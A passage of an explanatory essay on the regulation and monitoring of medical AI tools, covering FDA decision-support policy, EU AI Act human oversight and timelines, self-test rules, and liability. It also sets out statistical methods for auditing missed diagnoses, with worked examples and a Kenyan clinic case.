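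Software that gives a single answer is normally a device too, because the FDA considers a specific directive to be more than support. However, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An example is a program that uses a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics to recommend one antibiotic for a doctor to consider.

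One difficulty with this leniency is that the user may be relying on the software to find out whether only one option is appropriate. If the software wrongly rules out the alternatives, the doctor sees one wrong answer and no list that might make her reconsider. She may already know the alternatives, which is a reason to limit the leniency to professionals.

Software that advises patients or their carers does not qualify for the exemption, so device rules formally apply to software whose users usually cannot check its advice. But under older policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce those rules for some lower-risk software, and the guidance refers makers of patient software to these policies. Covington lists consumer-facing tools among the subjects the revision does not address. A company that sells a general chatbot could also argue that it does not intend the product for diagnosis, although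 many people use it that way.

Even when software is a device, this guidance does not specify what evidence the software needs. The guidance on waived laboratory tests is more useful for that, because it addresses how accurate a test is when untrained people use it.

### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table compares the abilities overseers should have with what a nurse can do if she cannot read the heart scan she has just made.

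| What Article 14 asks for | What the nurse can do |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for malfunctions | Learn its average error rates and notice a frozen screen, but not a wrong measurement |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that she may rely on it too much, without knowing on which scans |
| Interpret the output correctly | Understand that "abnormal" means "refer", but not judge whether the heart is abnormal |
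| Disregard or override the output | Do so, but only by guessing |
| Stop the system | Press the button |

She therefore has most of an overseer's formal powers, but none of them helps her catch a wrong measurement. Using them might do harm, because ignoring positive results at random leaves more sick people without help. Awareness of automation bias has the same weakness as a general warning about AI mistakes.

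Article 14 does not require the nurse to provide all the oversight herself. It requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and it lets makers build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. Image-quality checks and refusals could count as built-in measures, and a clinic could appoint a remote cardiologist as overseer. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clinic that simply named the nurse would probably not meet that standard.

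A patient who uses a tool at home has less protection. The Act's duties for "deployers" do not apply to someone using AI for a personal, non-professional purpose, so no organisation may be responsible for giving her a competent overseer, and she depends on whatever safeguards the maker has built in.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, the Act also normally requires two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 has no equivalent rule for medical tools. Such a rule for heart scans would help only if the reviewers could read the scans, since two novices would add little.

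Training requirements do not close the gap either, because knowing how AI works would not enable someone to read a heart scan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also softened the general duty to make sure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the revised article does not require any particular level of literacy.

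### When the EU rules apply

The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules, including Article 14. They will apply to AI medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that lawmakers rejected a proposal to move medical devices and laboratory tests to a section where most of the Act's requirements would not apply to them directly. Makers will have to meet the AI Act as well as the existing device regulations, which apply in the meantime.

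An earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to stand-alone systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include prioritising emergency calls and triaging emergency patients. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, written during the negotiations, notes that some medical devices may fall under this annex. The maker of an emergency triage tool may therefore have to comply by the 2027 date rather than in 2028.

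Older tools may stay exempt from the rules for much longer. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, they cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas adds that the maker can keep selling new units of the same model. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Other systems have no such deadline, so a private clinic could buy a 2028 design years later that has never had to meet the Act's oversight requirements.

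Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* gives the view of the organisations that assess medical devices before sale in the EU. They argue that one extra year is too little, because lawmakers let almost two years pass without setting up procedures for approving these organisations to assess AI.

### EU rules for self-tests

EU law deals with untrained users more directly in its rules on laboratory tests that people do at home. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation of 2017 requires makers of self-tests to check how well the tests perform when lay people use them, and their application must include results from studies with intended users. The design must allow for differences in skill, technique and surroundings, and must reduce the risk that users handle the test wrongly or misread the result. Where feasible, users must be able to verify that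 the test is working and must get a warning if it fails to give a valid result.

The instructions must explain what to do after a positive, negative or unclear result, and state that false results are possible. They must also tell users not to make medical decisions without consulting a health professional. The professional may be able to check the result, but people may be less likely to consult one after a negative result, and the advice is of little use in an emergency.

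For bedside tests by professionals, the regulation instead requires makers to check performance in relevant surroundings, such as ambulances and patients' homes. Neither this rule nor the self-test rules cover heart scans or chatbots, because both apply only to tests on samples from the body. The EU's separate regulation for other medical devices also requires designs that suit lay users, so makers of those devices could reasonably use the self-test rules as a model for their own studies.

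### Who should answer for a wrong output

A person overseeing a tool can notice things that it does not detect. A nurse may see that her patient is struggling to breathe although the scan is normal, and call an ambulance. A person can also explain the decision to the patient and stop a tool that has plainly broken down. These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they do not show that the person can find errors in the measurement. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economics researcher Johannes Walter criticises people who treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a human is looking over it.

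If the law holds the nurse responsible for errors she could not have recognised, she is blamed for harm she could not prevent. The case for autonomous devices whose makers are liable starts from this problem. The maker chooses the threshold, holds the test data and can correct the same fault in every device it has sold. If it also has to pay for the harm, it has a financial reason to correct those faults. One maker of an autonomous eye-screening system has accepted liability by contract, though this is still unusual.

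One problem with making the maker pay is that patients can claim only for errors they discover. If one missed case in ten leads to a claim, the maker pays for about a tenth of the harm from misses and has proportionally less incentive to prevent them.

Liability could also distort the threshold. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the tool should flag anyone with more than a 5% chance of disease. But if the maker pays the full cost of misses and only a tenth of the cost of false alarms, because clinics and patients bear the rest, its cheapest threshold is 0.1/(0.1 + 19), or about 0.5%. Clinics could then receive many more referrals than they can handle.

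The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People harmed by defective software will not have to prove that the maker was negligent, but they will generally still have to show that the software was defective. A tool with an advertised sensitivity of 87% will miss 13% of sick patients even when it works as promised, so a miss does not by itself prove a defect. A negotiated contract could cover these expected misses.

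It seems fairest to hold each person or company responsible for what they can control. The nurse can be responsible for scanning the right patient and carrying out the referral, the clinic for her training and the follow-up appointments, and the maker for the measurement. The defibrillator studies showed that both operators and equipment can cause errors, so this division works only if the device records what happened.

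### Why errors stay hidden

Few patients have another examination after a negative result. A programme that checks only positive results therefore detects its false alarms but not its misses, even if misses become much more common.

Suppose a clinic uses the example tool from earlier (95% sensitivity, 90% specificity) to screen 10,000 people, 200 of whom have the condition. The clinic then buys a new camera, which lowers the tool's sensitivity to 70%, and screens another 10,000 similar people.

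| | Old camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 1,170 | 1,120 |
| Positives confirmed by another examination | 190 | 140 |
| Sick people missed | 10 | 60 |
| Misses among negative results | 1 in 883 | 1 in 148 |

The tool now misses six times as many sick people, but the clinic sees only the first two rows. The share of positive results falls from 11.7% to 11.2%, which could easily be chance. The fall in confirmed cases is clearer, but the staff might conclude that fewer patients were ill or that fewer came back for the second examination.

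### Auditing negative results

The most direct remedy is to have experts review a random sample of negatives. The 3/n rule from accuracy studies also gives the sample size. If 1 in 1,000 negatives is a miss, the clinic has to review about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. At the median speed of remote review in the leg-vein study, this would take a specialist about 111 hours.

Finding one miss also gives only a rough idea of how common misses are. If the audit of 3,000 finds exactly one, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 540 to less than 1 in 100,000. Audits are much better at revealing a serious failure. With the new camera, checking about 440 negatives would give a 95% chance of finding a miss.

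The clinic can save work by auditing more of the cases that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the tenth of negatives closest to the threshold contains 60% of the misses. Misses are then six times as common there as among all negatives, and an audit of about 500 of these cases has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The clinic should still sample some lower-scoring cases, because the tool can also give a very low score to a case it should have flagged.

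An auditor can miss errors too. If she recognises 90% of the missed cases she reviews, about 3,300 audits are needed instead of 3,000. She cannot find a disease that the image does not show, for example because a nurse scanned the wrong part of a lung. To detect those errors, a specialist has to re-examine some of the patients, preferably soon after the first scan. Reviewing a chatbot conversation has the same limit, because the user may never have mentioned the relevant symptom.

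The clinic also has to keep the original images. Defibrillators are easier to audit than many tools because they record the heart's signal. The Dutch researchers used these recordings to find missed shocks.

### Later outcomes

A programme can also link its results to hospital records, cancer registries or death certificates. The Copenhagen researchers used a national registry to identify the emergency calls that involved a cardiac arrest, including those the model had not flagged. Linkage can cover every patient without a specialist reviewing each one, and the records show the misses that led to serious illness.

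But record linkage is slow and incomplete. If 60% of missed patients reach a hospital within a year and linkage identifies 80% of those, the programme will learn of only 48% of its misses. In the meantime, it may screen thousands more people with the same faulty tool. Some patients will move away or die without a diagnosis. Others will develop the disease after the test, so a later diagnosis does not prove that the tool missed anything. Linkage may be impossible in places with few doctors and poor records, where untrained operators may be most useful.

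### Differences between sites

Tracking the share of positives and refusals at each clinic takes little effort and does not require anyone to know the right answers. Suppose a clinic scans 200 people a month and normally gets about 24 positives. The number would usually vary between 15 and 33 by chance alone, so 40 positives would be a good reason to inspect the equipment. A sudden rise in refusals could mean that a lens is dirty or a new nurse needs help.

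Staff can't tell from these figures whether a tool is faulty or the mix of patients has changed. Missed cases of a rare disease are also hard to detect from them, because even the new camera in the example barely changed the share of positives. If a programme follows 50 clinics and investigates every result that chance would produce only 5% of the time, it will investigate two or three clinics a month that have no problem. A low refusal rate may look reassuring when the tool is accepting bad images, as happened at the Indian health centre.

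### Incident reports

Incident reports depend on someone noticing a problem. An untrained operator can report a device that will not switch on or an alert that never appears, but is unlikely to report a wrong "normal" result. Doctors who see the patient later are better placed to report it, but they may not know that a tool was involved. The patient should therefore leave with a written result that gives the tool's name and version, the date, and an address for reporting problems.

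Calculating a failure rate from reports also requires knowing how often people use the device, which was the problem with the defibrillator reports. Reports might rise because a device has got worse or because more people own one, and they might fall only because people have stopped reporting.

### When to withdraw a tool

A programme should decide before release what would make it suspend the tool. Otherwise staff may explain away each bad result, especially if they have come to depend on the tool. For example, a clinic that expects three misses in an audit of 3,000 could agree to suspend the tool if it finds eight or more. If the miss rate has not changed, the clinic has about a 1% chance of suspending the tool. If misses have become three times as common, the chance is about 68%, and with the new camera the clinic would almost certainly suspend it.

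A stricter limit would catch moderate failures more often but cause more unnecessary shutdowns. The clinic could also repeat the audit every few months, though each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm.

Switching the tool off may also harm patients. Even with the new camera, it finds 140 of the 200 sick people, while a clinic with no other screening might find very few before symptoms appear. The rule should specify what replaces the tool, such as the old camera, an earlier version of the software or a specialist who reads every image. A severe fault may justify stopping at once, but for a moderate one it may be better to send more cases for review.

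People whom the faulty tool has already cleared also need follow-up. If the clinic stored their images, it can run them through a corrected version of the tool or have specialists read them, then call back those who may be ill. If it kept only the "normal" results, it has to invite everyone back or accept that some will remain undiagnosed.

### Monitoring in practice at Penda

Penda Health's rollout of AI Consult in Kenya used several of these methods, which revealed different problems. Tracking of unresolved alerts showed that the tool was making little difference at first, while a safety report drew attention to the infant's death. The physicians' review included visits that had ended with a green tick, so it also worked as an audit of negatives. Diagnostic errors were common enough in those visits that a random sample of 14 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

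The methods also had gaps. If the officer had failed to look for a sign, the physicians could not learn about it from the notes, and seriously ill patients may have been less likely to answer the follow-up calls. Penda had help from a research team and the model's maker. A rural clinic with one nurse would need the maker or a national programme to do most of the monitoring.
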